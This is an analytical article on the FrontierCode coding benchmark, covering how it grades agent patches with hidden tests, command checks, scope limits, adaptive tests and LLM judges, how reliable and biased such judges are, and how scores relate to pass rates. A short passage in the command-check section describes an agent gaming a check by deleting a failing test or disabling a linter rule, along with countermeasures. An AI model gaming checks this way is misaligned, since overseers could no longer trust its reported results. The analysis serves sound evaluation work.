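The difference is small on the full sets. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59% of DeepSWE's tasks in *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) and scored 51.8% on FrontierCode Extended. The gap in pass rates may be even smaller, because DeepSWE gives every passing solution full marks, while FrontierCode deducts marks for lesser faults. At least 51.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions on FrontierCode must therefore have passed, and the share could be close to 59%.

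The order of the models is better evidence that the two benchmarks measure different things. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, 67% to 59%, but lost on FrontierCode Diamond, 6.3% to 13.4%. Stricter criteria could explain the reversal, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how they run the agents.

Strict criteria let Cognition test judgement on the small changes that make up much of a maintainer's work. The risk is that a benchmark's author can make any task harder by adding demands, including some that few maintainers would insist on. Requiring larger changes also makes a task harder, but relies less on anyone's taste. Version 2.0 has both stricter criteria and larger changes.

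### Why the tasks are private

Lu and colleagues do not plan to release the tasks, because AI companies might then train on them, deliberately or by accident, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Cognition offers to evaluate the models of any developer who wants a score.

The prompts, hidden tests and grading criteria are secret, but the repositories are public. If 60% of the reference solutions differ from the merged changes, the other 40% are probably in the projects' public code. A model that had memorised one of them would have an advantage, though it would still have to write suitable tests and follow the rules in the prompt. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the prompts to its developer's servers.

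On launch day, swyx predicted in streamer45's thread that models would score above 80% on Main in less than a year, and said it would happen that quickly because the benchmark relies on open-source code. swyx hoped to build a private version from problems that companies had encountered in their own code.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check whether the unstated expectations are reasonable, whether the Diamond tasks are hard or merely faulty, or whether the patches are as small as Cognition reports. They also can't rerun the tests to confirm a score. Cognition sells its own coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

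By contrast, Datacurve lets anyone run DeepSWE with a single command. The benchmark's 113 tasks are public, so the *Catalog* could describe all of them, but future models may also be trained on them.

As a compromise, Scale AI published only part of SWE-Bench Pro, which was still enough for OpenAI to find out how many of the public problems were broken. Cognition's announcement includes one full prompt that outsiders can examine.

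## Checks that run the code or measure the patch

Lu and colleagues describe how FrontierCode grades patches. A task's author writes a list of rubric items, each covering one requirement for the patch, and chooses a method for checking each item. Five of the methods run code or measure the patch, sometimes using an LLM. In a sixth, an LLM judges the patch's style and design.

| Check | What the grader does | The agent passes if | Quality measured |
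|---|---|---|---|
| Injected tests ("classical") | adds hidden test files, runs them and removes them | every test passes | correct behaviour |
| Command | runs a shell command | the command finishes without an error | no damage to existing features; clean build and formatting |
| Reverse-classical | runs the agent's own tests on the base commit | the tests fail | meaningful tests |
| Scope | checks which files changed, by how much and sometimes where | the changes stay within set limits | restraint |
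| Adaptive | adjusts the tests or the agent's code with a language model, then runs the tests | the adjusted tests pass | correct behaviour where many solutions are valid |

The online shop from the earlier example can show how these work. Suppose this function puts an item in the basket, and an issue asks that it refuse negative prices:

```python
def add_item(basket, name, price):
    basket.append((name, price))
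```

A correct fix adds two lines:

```python
def add_item(basket, name, price):
    if price < 0:
        raise ValueError("Price must not be negative")
    basket.append((name, price))
```

### Injected tests

The grader copies test files that the agent has never seen into the patched project and runs them. A hidden test for the shop might try prices of −1, −2 and −0.01, and confirm that the basket still accepts a free item. If any test fails, the agent fails the check. The grader then deletes the test files so that they can't affect other checks, such as a count of changed lines.

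SWE-bench works in much the same way, and its weaknesses apply here too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original human contributor changed. An agent can therefore break a feature whose tests are in another file and still pass. In FrontierCode, a command check that runs all of the project's existing tests can close this gap.

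Nor could a test of the program's output have caught Claude Opus 4.8's mistake in the jsonschema task, because the output was correct.

Some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of agent training, ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access and excluded 17 of the 500 tasks. In nine, the tests needed the internet, for example to upload a file to a public website, so they timed out regardless of what the agent had written. In two others, the human-written fix failed its own tests, and in one, the tests passed before anyone had changed the code.

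Flaky tests are harder to spot because they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. To filter them out, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes running each candidate task's tests several times and keeping only the tasks with consistent results.

### Command checks

For a command check, the grader runs a command in the patched project. The command might compile the code, run a linter or run the existing tests. The agent passes the check if the command's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, is zero. By convention, zero means success and any other number means an error.

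A command can also enforce the formatting rule in the jsonschema prompt. That project's build command is `make`, and once the agent's patch is committed, one line is enough:

```sh
make && git diff --exit-code
```

The second half runs only if the build succeeds, and it returns an error if the build has changed any file. If the agent left its code badly formatted, `make` would reformat it and the check would fail.

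Exit codes are a reliable signal if the grader records the right one. After excluding nine runs that produced no valid exit code, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Factory*, compared exit codes with their own reading of 2,085 test logs from projects in four languages, and the two agreed every time. Their scripts save the exit code immediately after the tests finish, because the next command would overwrite it. A script that runs `make test | tee log.txt` to keep a copy of the output gets the wrong code by default, because the shell returns the exit code of `tee`, the copying program, which is normally zero even when the tests fail.

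Running the existing tests shows whether the patch has damaged other features, but sometimes a correct patch should break a test. Suppose an old test puts a voucher in the basket as an item costing −5, and the fix makes that test fail. The agent then has to work out whether the test is out of date or the shop really uses negative prices for vouchers, in which case the fix needs an exception.

SWE-bench avoids such cases by ignoring any test that passed before the human fix and failed after it, according to Jimenez and colleagues. A command that runs the full test suite includes those tests, so the agent has to deal with them as a human contributor would.

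An agent could also get a zero exit code dishonestly by deleting the voucher test or switching off a linter rule. SWE-bench counts a missing test as a failure, which prevents the first trick. A FrontierCode author could prevent both with a scope check that forbids changes to certain files.

### Running the agent's tests backwards

When a prompt asks the agent to write tests, the grader has to judge those too. A test that passes regardless of what the code does is worthless, but in a normal run it looks the same as a good one. The reverse-classical check runs the agent's tests on the code as it was before the agent's fix. The tests should fail, because the problem is still present.

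Suppose the agent fixes the shop and adds this test:

```python
def test_negative_price():
    basket = []
    add_item(basket, "tea", 3)
    assert len(basket) == 1
```

Despite its name, the test never tries a negative price. It passes on the fixed code and on the original code, so the agent fails the check. This version is better:

```python
def test_negative_price():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
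        add_item([], "tea", -2)
```

The test requires an error when the price is −2. The original function accepts −2 without raising one, so the test fails on the base commit and the agent passes the check.

Models do write tests that miss a bug or even confirm it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared the tests that models wrote from buggy code and from the corrected code. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 4,515 tests from the buggy code. Only 88 exposed the bug, while 187 checked for the faulty behaviour, so they passed on the buggy code and failed on the corrected version. From the corrected code, the model wrote 4,553 tests, of which 372 could expose the bug and 27 checked for the faulty behaviour.

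The reverse check rejects tests that confirm a bug, because they pass on the base commit. It also rejects tests that never reach the faulty code, which *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) lists as a common error in AI-written tests.

But a test can fail on the base commit for a trivial reason. Suppose the agent moves its price check into a new function called `check_price` and writes this:

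```python
from shop import check_price

def test_negative_price():
    check_price(3)
```

The original code has no `check_price`, so Python stops with an import error before it runs the test. If the grader counts the error as a failure, the agent passes, even though the test would accept a `check_price` that does nothing.

Guo and colleagues found the same problem when they built benchmark tasks automatically. They looked for tasks whose tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and counted any non-zero exit code as a failure. Of the 778 tasks that seemed to qualify, 60 had tests that could not run before the fix, usually because a function or other software was missing.

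A test can fail trivially even more easily in a compiled language, because calling a missing function stops the whole test program from compiling. In the jsonschema task, any C++ test that calls the new `LOG_WARNING()` would fail on the base commit, no matter how little it checks. A shell-script test that runs the finished program and reads its output would not have this problem, since the program already exists.

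Cognition could require that the tests run and then fail on a wrong result. That would work for many bug fixes, but it would reject good tests for new features, which often have to call something that doesn't exist yet. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which has to distinguish the same kinds of failure, records import errors and missing attributes but does not automatically discard the tasks, because some are valid, such as when the issue is about an import error.

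A test can also fail for the right reason and still be too weak. One example in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) comes from sympy, which sometimes printed formulas without the brackets around a denominator such as 1/*x*, and so changed their meaning. The study compares three tests for this bug:

- A rigorous test requires the exact correct output. It accepts the human fix and rejects a wrong fix that rearranges the formula to avoid the problem.
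- A lax test only requires the output to differ from the known wrong text, and accepts both fixes.
- A misaligned test requires the rearranged formula, so it accepts the wrong fix and rejects the correct one.

All three fail on the original code, so all three would pass a reverse check.

To measure how common lax tests are, the study had a language model write flawed versions of each human fix, such as one that hides the symptom or works only for particular inputs. It then counted how often a generated test accepted a flawed version that the human-written test rejected. The study used this measure to split 1,104 generated tests into a stricter and a laxer half. All of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. Giving an agent one of the stricter tests as guidance raised its success rate at fixing the bug from 67.3% to 75.8%. With the laxer tests, the agent fixed 69.5% of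 the bugs, the same share as without them.

A test should therefore at least fail on the base commit. Lu and colleagues also argue that this check shows the agent "understood the problem well enough to write an effective test". That may be true of some agents, but passing the check is weak evidence that the fix works. When one agent wrote both the fix and the test in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, 166 of its fixes were wrong, and 80 of those came with a test that correctly failed on the original code and passed on the human fix.

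Lu and colleagues describe running the agent's tests only on the base commit. This check alone would accept a test that always fails, such as one containing only `assert False`. Running the project's full test suite as a command check would catch such a test, as long as the suite includes the agent's tests. The jsonschema prompt helps with this by requiring the agent to register any new tests with the build.

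They also don't specify whether all the agent's tests must fail or only one. A careful contributor to the shop might add a second test to confirm that free items still work, which should pass both before and after the fix. If every test has to fail, that extra test would make the contributor fail the check. If one failure is enough, a contributor can pass with one good test and any number of empty ones.

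The method also doesn't suit tasks that only reorganise code. Such a change shouldn't alter the program's behaviour, so a good test of that behaviour would already pass on the base commit.

### Limits on what the agent may change

A maintainer has to read every changed line, so a patch that also tidies unrelated code takes longer to review and is more likely to clash with other people's work. The scope check can combine three kinds of rule. For the shop, the task's author might set these:

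- **Files:** the agent may change `shop.py` and anything in the `tests` folder, but nothing else.
- **Size:** the patch may have at most 40 changed lines, in at most three files.
- **Semantic:** within `shop.py`, all changes must be inside `add_item`.

An ordinary program can enforce the rules on files and size. Authors can also require the agent to delete a particular file, or limit how many lines the project grows by. The semantic rule needs a language model to read the patch and decide where a change falls or what kind it is.

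Suppose an agent adds the two-line fix to `add_item` and writes a 12-line test. It also renames a variable in the function that adds up the bill, which alters five lines of `shop.py`. Git, which records the project's changes, counts an altered line as one removed and one added, so the patch has 2 + 12 + 10 = 24 changed lines.

The patch passes the file rule because it touches only `shop.py` and a file in `tests`. It also passes the size rule, with 24 lines in two files. It fails the semantic rule because it renames a variable outside `add_item`. The code works and the new name may be an improvement, but the rename wasn't requested.

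The same rule would also reject some good patches. If the agent put its price check in a new function above `add_item`, other parts of the shop could use it too. Many maintainers would prefer that design, but the change would fall outside the permitted function. The author has to foresee such alternatives or write a looser rule, for example one that allows any change that helps check prices. A looser rule relies more on the language model's judgement.

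A size limit based on the reference solution may similarly rule out a longer but equally good approach. Lu and colleagues do not state whether lines in test files count. If they do, an agent could exceed the limit by writing thorough tests.

The rules on files are the least likely to go wrong. They can also fail an agent for leaving debugging files behind, a fault that METR's study did not count.

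### Tests that adapt to the agent's code

Adaptive tests are meant to prevent false negatives over names and wording. Suppose the shop's reference solution puts the price check in a function called `check_price`, and the hidden test calls it directly:

```python
from shop import check_price

def test_negative_price():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="Price must not be negative"):
        check_price(-2)
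```

An agent that has never seen this test names its function `validate_price` and writes a different error message. Its code is correct but fails. Cognition's answer is a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to edit the test to fit the agent's code:

```python
from shop import validate_price

def test_negative_price():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="Negative prices are not allowed"):
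        validate_price(-2)
```

The name and the wording have changed, but the test still requires an error for a price of −2. The grader then runs the adjusted test as usual. Mutagent can instead edit the application code, for example by adding a line that makes `check_price` a second name for `validate_price`.

With this kind of editing, many of the correct patches that SWE-bench's tests reject could have passed. The pylint test that imported `get_annotation` would have used whatever name the agent had chosen. Guo and colleagues give a similar example from attrs, a Python library, where the hidden tests import a function called `to_bool`. An agent that named the same function `to_boolean` would fail every test.

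Mutagent is unlikely to help when tests cover work missing from the prompt, as in the sympy task where the prompt described one issue and the tests covered three. The missing work is real behaviour, so editing it out of the tests would change the task.

Other benchmark designers have dealt with arbitrary names in simpler ways. Jimenez and colleagues discarded every SWE-bench task whose tests showed an import error or a missing attribute before the human fix, but the pylint task was still in SWE-bench Verified years later. *SWE-rebench* suggests how the filter can miss such tasks, since SWE-bench ran some projects' tests with shortened error messages, which can hide the cause of a failure. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) keeps the affected tasks but labels them so that people training agents can leave them out. Scale AI put the names in the prompts for SWE-Bench Pro.

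Discarding the tasks removes many that add new functions, and adding functions is a large part of ordinary programming. Listing the names in the prompt makes it longer and gives away part of the design. Mutagent lets authors keep both the short prompt and a strict test.

The language model may edit too much. Suppose `validate_price` returns `False` for a negative price instead of raising an error, and `add_item` ignores the result, so the shop still accepts negative prices. If mutagent treats the difference as a matter of style and rewrites the test to expect `False`, the test passes and the grader accepts a broken patch. Editing the application code carries a similar risk, because mutagent could add a small connecting function that raises an error when `validate_price` returns `False`, supplying the behaviour that the agent left out.

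Research on AI-written tests gives some reason to worry about this. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* found that when one agent wrote both the fix and the test, both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. The agent had probably misread the issue and carried the mistake into both. A model that edits a test after reading the agent's code could likewise carry the agent's mistake into the test. The risk should be smaller for mutagent, because it starts from a test the task's author has already checked.

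Mutagent could also edit too little. If it misses one name, a correct patch still fails. Lu and colleagues rightly describe the tests as deterministic, meaning they give the same result every time on the same code, but the editing may not be. The language model could adjust a test differently from one run to the next, so the same patch might pass once and fail once.

Allowing mutagent to change only names and message texts would prevent the worst of these errors, and an ordinary program could enforce the limit. But valid solutions also differ in larger ways, such as the order of a function's arguments or whether the agent wrote one function or two, and under the limit those solutions would be false negatives again. Lu and colleagues describe no such limit and report no separate error rate for mutagent.

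## Judging code quality with a language model

FrontierCode's sixth check covers qualities that tests can't measure directly, such as whether code is readable or fits the project's design. Lu and colleagues write that a language model reviews the agent's patch against a written prompt, and the patch passes if the model's score reaches a threshold. On launch day, swyx estimated that about 60% of the benchmark's roughly 3,000 rubric items work this way, which would be about 1,800 items, or 12 per task.

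### What the judge reads

Suppose the online shop already has a function called `is_valid_price`, which the rest of the program uses. The two-line fix with `if price < 0` works but ignores that function. If the shop later sets a minimum price, someone has to remember to change the rule in two places. The task's author could write this criterion:

> The patch checks the price with the existing function `is_valid_price` and does not add a second rule of its own.

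The judge receives the patch and the criterion and returns a score. If the score is 2 out of 10 and the threshold is 7, the agent fails the item. An ordinary program that searched the patch for `is_valid_price` would accept a patch that mentions the name only in a comment, and would reject one that calls another existing function that uses `is_valid_price`.

Such a judge needs little instruction. A judge prompt in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) contains the patch, the rubric and an instruction to return scores in a machine-readable format. *MathlibPR* requires much more from its AI reviewers, including a merge-readiness score from 0 to 1, ratings on eight aspects of the pull request, and the smallest set of changes needed before merging. FrontierCode's judge has a narrower job because each item covers one criterion. Lu and colleagues mention only the patch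 as its input. If the judge sees nothing else, the criterion has to specify that `is_valid_price` exists.

Lu and colleagues prefer tests for anything a program can check reliably, and use a language model to judge matters like idiomatic code and architecture. That division makes sense because models can be unreliable at judging whether code is correct. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models judged 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and even the best, GPT-4-turbo, was often wrong.

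### The LOG_WARNING task

The jsonschema task is the one case where outsiders can examine a disputed criterion. It asks for a helper with the signature `auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream &`, which means that the function returns an output stream, a channel to which the program can send text. A simple version would be:

```cpp
inline auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
  std::cerr << "warning: ";
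  return std::cerr;
}
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s standard error stream. The operator `<<` sends text to the stream on its left and returns that stream, so a caller can chain several pieces of text. The maintainer wants each long warning written as one chain starting with `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used `LOG_WARNING()` for only the first line and sent the rest directly to `std::cerr`.

The output is the same for now because the helper returns `std::cerr`. If a maintainer later changed the helper to write to a log file, warnings written as a single chain would need no edits. With Claude Opus 4.8's patch, the maintainer would have to find and fix every long warning. The objection is about more than style because the task is meant to put all warnings under the control of one function.

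The prompt partly supports both readings. Its first instruction is to "encapsulate all warning logs" in the helper, and a line sent straight to `std::cerr` is not encapsulated. But a later instruction is to use the helper for every instance of `warning: <message>`. Only the first line of a long warning has that prefix, so an agent that searched for the prefix and replaced each match would have followed this instruction exactly. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` again for the second line would not work, because it would print the prefix twice.

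On balance the expectation is fair. The first sentence states the goal, and the return type shows how to achieve it, since returning a stream lets the caller keep writing to it. Cognition's announcement of version 2.0 describes a similar standard, that an agent should be able to infer unstated correctness requirements from the instructions and the existing code. Still, one more sentence in the prompt would have removed the doubt. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same choice consistently, so the failure was not a one-off mistake.

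Lu and colleagues don't state which method checks this criterion, but it suits an LLM judge. A search for `std::cerr` would also flag error messages unrelated to warnings. A judge could distinguish these from warnings, and could accept a patch that builds the whole message before passing it to the helper.

### Whose idea of quality?

In the Hacker News thread about the launch, one commenter objected that "no one knows or can agree on" what code quality is. The commenter argued that people can't measure it in human code, so there is little reason to trust a measurement of it in AI code. Another replied that measuring something does not require universal consensus, and that many good measures exist. A third asked for a measure other than line counts and complexity formulas, but the reply did not include one.

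Cognition's approach does not need a universal measure of code quality. Lu and colleagues concede that designing a rubric is "inherently subjective" and write that the maintainers "define what 'mergeable' means in their repo". The LOG_WARNING criterion, for example, records what one project's maintainer would refuse to merge, rather than a rule for good C++ in general.

An experiment at Google gives this approach some support. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three of the study's authors judged 52 AI-written patches for five bugs. All the patches had passed the relevant test. Each rater first wrote their own list of requirements for a valid fix, then labelled every patch valid or invalid. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

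With separate lists, the three raters reached a kappa of only 0.31. They disagreed, for example, about the cause of a bug or whether to tolerate unnecessary changes. When two raters used the same list, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. The three then wrote improved lists together and gave them to three new raters, who reached a kappa of 0.66.

So people can agree fairly well on whether a patch is acceptable once someone has written down what acceptable means. The same experiment also supports the sceptics, because the verdict depended heavily on who wrote the list of criteria. When a single rater judged the same patches twice, using two different lists, the two sets of verdicts agreed with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49.

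FrontierCode scores also depend on which maintainers wrote the criteria. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer of the same project might have written different criteria. A FrontierCode score therefore measures how well an agent satisfies particular maintainers of particular projects, which is narrower than "code quality". A benchmark can measure this if the judge applies the criteria as the maintainers who wrote them would.

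### How often judges agree with people

Shi and colleagues also tested a setup close to FrontierCode's. They took 115 patches for 48 bugs in Google's internal code, again only patches that passed the test. A language model drafted a list of requirements for each bug, and two developers reviewed and corrected it. Three people then labelled each patch using the list and settled their disagreements by discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same patches with the same lists. The study's published rates imply these counts:

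| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People found the patch valid (44) | 41 | 3 |
| People found the patch invalid (71) | 22 | 49 |

The judge agreed with the people on 90 of the 115 patches, or 78%. Some of that agreement is luck. The judge accepted 55% of the patches and the people 38%, so two graders accepting patches at random at those rates would agree 0.55 × 0.38 + 0.45 × 0.62 = 49% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judge covered:

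(0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.57

The judge accepted 22 of the 71 invalid patches, nearly a third, but rejected only 3 of the 44 valid ones. If FrontierCode's judge erred in the same way, the benchmark's scores would be too high. People also found many of the patches hard to judge. The three raters initially disagreed on 34 of the 115, including 14 of the 22 that the judge wrongly accepted. On the other 81, the judge's kappa was 0.75.

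The judge's 25 errors came from overlooked requirements (10), unnecessary changes (9) and unclear wording in the lists (6). FrontierCode can catch some unnecessary changes without the judge by limiting a patch's size and the files it touches. In a larger batch, the judge rejected five patches, citing compilation errors, although all five had compiled and passed their test. This is another reason to leave such checks to programs.

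Kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.38 when the judge used the model's drafts without the developers' corrections, and to 0.39 when it used the original human fix instead of a list. The developers had corrected 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting needless demands. Some drafts would have made the judge reject any solution that differed from the original fix. FrontierCode uses handwritten criteria, which should help for the same reason.

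*ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, had several people and a language model decide whether submissions broke explicit requirements. The model matched the people's majority vote 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and disagreed with it on about one decision in seven. FrontierCode's narrow criteria are probably closer to these yes-or-no questions than to Google's overall verdicts.

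Results are worse when nobody defines the quality being judged. He, Shan and colleagues (*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, 2026) tested newer models on existing collections of human ratings. In one collection, nine computer science students had each rated the readability of 124 Java methods from 1 to 5. The students barely agreed, scoring 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but gives partial credit for near misses.

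He and colleagues compared each model's ratings with the median human rating. To make the comparison fair, they also compared each person's ratings with the median of the other people's ratings.

| What people rated | One person against the others | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of Java methods | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| How well a commit message describes the change | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
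| How well it explains the reason | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Whether a summary of Java code covers its content | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Models and students should both be compared with a median, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than a single person. Mistral Large, an older model, scored 0.28 on readability against a median. That is higher than the 0.23 students scored against each other, but lower than the 0.40 a student typically scored against a median. Claims that an LLM judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other often depend on comparing the model with a median but people with other individuals.

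Newer models were not consistently better judges than older ones, and two methods that combine several judgements had mixed results. One, CodeVisionary, scored 0.52 on readability, which is at least as good as a person, but only 0.37 on whether commit messages explained the reason for a change.

None of these people were maintainers reviewing pull requests, and students rating readability without a project in mind are a poor model for FrontierCode. Still, the results suggest that a criterion like "the code is readable" would be close to useless, while one that specifies a function and how to use it could work well. Lu and colleagues publish too few criteria to show which kind is more common.

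Moderate error rates can also add up. Suppose a task has three LLM-judged blockers, and the judge wrongly fails a good patch on each one 7% of the time, the rate at which Google's judge wrongly failed whole patches. If the errors are independent, about a fifth of good patches would fail at least one blocker and score zero.

### Longer patches and familiar models

A judge that is biased toward one model's code can distort the ranking. Random errors matter less because they largely cancel out when Cognition compares models over hundreds of judged items, and a judge that is equally lenient to every model leaves the ranking roughly intact.

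*Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that early research found LLM judges agreed closely with people but favored longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. Position should not matter in FrontierCode if the judge reads one patch at a time. Length could matter, and favoring longer patches would make the judge agree less with maintainers, who rejected some patches in METR's study for being too wordy. However, the early research used general questions rather than code patches, and FrontierCode's size limits should curb the longest patches.

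A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addressed this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with independent reference judgements. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated the bias with a statistical model and found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly any in weaker Claude models. It also found that Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers.

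*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the other judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias, so deleting an agent's name from a patch would probably not solve the problem.

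The preference can extend to other models from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* cites a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found it in rubric-based grading, which FrontierCode uses. A precise criterion makes grading less subjective but doesn't necessarily remove the bias. The bias may have inflated Claude Opus 4.8's lead at launch if Cognition's judge is a Claude model, or shrunk it if the judge is a GPT model.

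### What Cognition has disclosed about its judge

Lu and colleagues disclose the general method and the kinds of quality they ask the judge to assess. They also ask each task's author to record the reason for every rubric item. For the LOG_WARNING task, an interactive demonstration shows which rubric items each model's patch passed.

Cognition does not name the judge model, give the threshold, or say whether every item uses the same threshold. Lowering the threshold would let through more bad patches but reject fewer good ones. Cognition also does not say whether the judge scores each patch once or several times, or whether the judge stays the same as new agents are tested. Epoch AI's description of version 1.1 does not name the model either, and Cognition's announcement of version 2.0 refers readers to the original post for its grading methods.

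*Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that verdicts on code depend on the judge model, the task format and the prompt wording, and that smaller models often accept incorrect code. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), which grades AI-written review comments, reports a kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.75 when it validated its judge against an explicit rubric, and 0.616 in a cross-check with a second judge model.

Cognition has not published how often the judge agrees with the maintainers, which is the most important missing figure. The published error rate covers the whole grader, so reliable tests could keep it low even if the judge were weak. The maintainers who wrote the criteria could label a sample of patches on each criterion, and Cognition could publish the agreement rate without revealing any of its private tasks.

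## How the checks become a score

The maintainer who writes a FrontierCode task marks each rubric item as a blocker or a non-blocker. Lu and colleagues define blockers as criteria that a maintainer would consider "hard stops during code review". Many test whether the code works, but others set limits on its speed or scope, and one in the jsonschema task is about how the agent writes long warnings. Non-blockers cover things like style, type safety and readability, which a reviewer might comment on without refusing the patch. The maintainer also gives each item a weight relative to the others.

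### Scoring one attempt

- If the patch fails any blocker, its score is 0.
- Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the items it meets, divided by the total weight of all items.

Here is a possible rubric for the online shop, with three patches:

| Rubric item | Type | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basket refuses negative prices | blocker | 4 | met | met | met |
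| The project's existing tests pass | blocker | 2 | met | met | missed |
| The agent's own test fails on the old code | non-blocker | 2 | met | missed | met |
| The patch reuses `is_valid_price` | non-blocker | 1 | met | missed | met |
| The error message names the item | non-blocker | 1 | missed | met | met |
| **Score** | | | **9/10 = 0.9** | **7/10 = 0.7** | **0** |

Patch C meets items worth 8 of the 10 points, more than patch B, but it scores the same as an empty patch because it breaks an existing test.

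Cognition has not published the exact formula. Lu and colleagues call the score a "weighted aggregate" of the items a patch passes, so dividing by the total weight is an assumption, though a natural one for a percentage score. It is also unclear whether blockers count towards the weights. They probably do, since Lu and colleagues describe the maintainer as weighting every criterion. If only non-blockers counted, patch A would score 3/4 and patch B 1/4.

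The more blockers a task has, the less likely an agent is to clear them all. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of clearing each blocker, it has a 60% chance of clearing all 10 blockers on one task but only a 49% chance of clearing all 14 on another. Real failures tend to occur together, so the actual drop is smaller. Cognition added 43% more blockers in version 2.0, roughly the same proportional increase as from 10 to 14.

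### Why 13.4% does not mean that 86.6% would be rejected

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at the shop task. Two produce patches A and B, and the other three each fail a blocker.

- **Pass rate:** two of the five attempts clear every blocker, so the pass rate is 40%.
- **Score:** (0.9 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 32%.

The score is the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the passing patches, here 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. It can't be higher than the pass rate, and the two are equal only if every passing patch is perfect. In this example, 60% of the patches fail the rubric, but someone who saw only the 32% score might think a maintainer would reject 68%.

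Hyrax, whose product checks AI-written pull requests before submitting them, made this mistake in the blog post *FrontierCode: 86.6% of AI PRs Fail the Merge Bar* (2026). Hyrax subtracted Claude Opus 4.8's Diamond score of 13.4% from 100% and concluded that maintainers would reject 86.6% of the model's pull requests. If the passing patches scored 80% on average, the pass rate would be 13.4% / 0.8, or about 17%, and 83% would fail.

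Both figures are public for one model. Cognition wrote on X that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on Extended with a pass rate of 57.6%. Its rejection rate was therefore 42.4%, not the 46.2% found by subtracting the score from 100%. Dividing 53.8 by 57.6 shows that its passing patches earned about 93% of the available weight on average. (If Cognition chose the best reasoning effort separately for each figure, the share is at least 93%.) So most of the lost marks came from blockers rather than lesser faults.

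If Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches were equally good, its pass rate on Diamond would be about 14.4%, and Hyrax's figure would be only one point too high. A bigger mistake is to apply a result from the 50 hardest tasks to AI pull requests in general. On the 50 easiest tasks, the same model scored about 87%, so at least that share of its attempts passed. Also, an automatic grader, not a maintainer, rejected the failing patches, using criteria that maintainers had written beforehand.

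Models can also rank differently by score than by pass rate. A model that passes half the time, with each passing patch scoring 0.7, gets 35% overall. One that passes 40% of the time, with each passing patch scoring 0.9, gets 36%, although a maintainer could merge fewer of its patches. Cognition reports both measures, but Epoch AI's chart of version 1.1 shows only the score.

### Five attempts and "pass@5"

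A single run of an agent is a poor guide to its ability. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models in two harnesses, ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, with two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and these small differences led to different solutions. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation.

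Cognition runs each model five times on every task, at every reasoning effort the model offers, which makes 250 attempts per effort for Diamond. It averages the five results for each effort and reports the effort with the highest average.

Epoch AI calls this average "mean@5". In streamer45's Hacker News thread, swyx instead wrote that "our reporting was pass@5", but pass@5 normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Pass^5 is the chance that all five succeed. In the shop example, two of the agent's five attempts passed, so its pass@5 is 100% and its pass^5 is 0%.

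Bjarnason and colleagues give the general formulas. If *c* of an agent's *m* attempts at a task succeeded, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, then:

- pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)
- pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

If two of five attempts succeed, there are ten ways to choose a pair of attempts. Three of those pairs contain only failures and one contains only successes, so pass@2 is 70% and pass^2 is 10%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

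The choice of measure makes a large difference. DeepSWE-preview, a model unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark, solved 34.4% of the tasks per attempt in one of the two harnesses, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If Claude Opus 4.8's 13.4% were a pass@5, its average per attempt would probably be much lower. Lu and colleagues clearly describe an average, so swyx probably just meant that there were five attempts.

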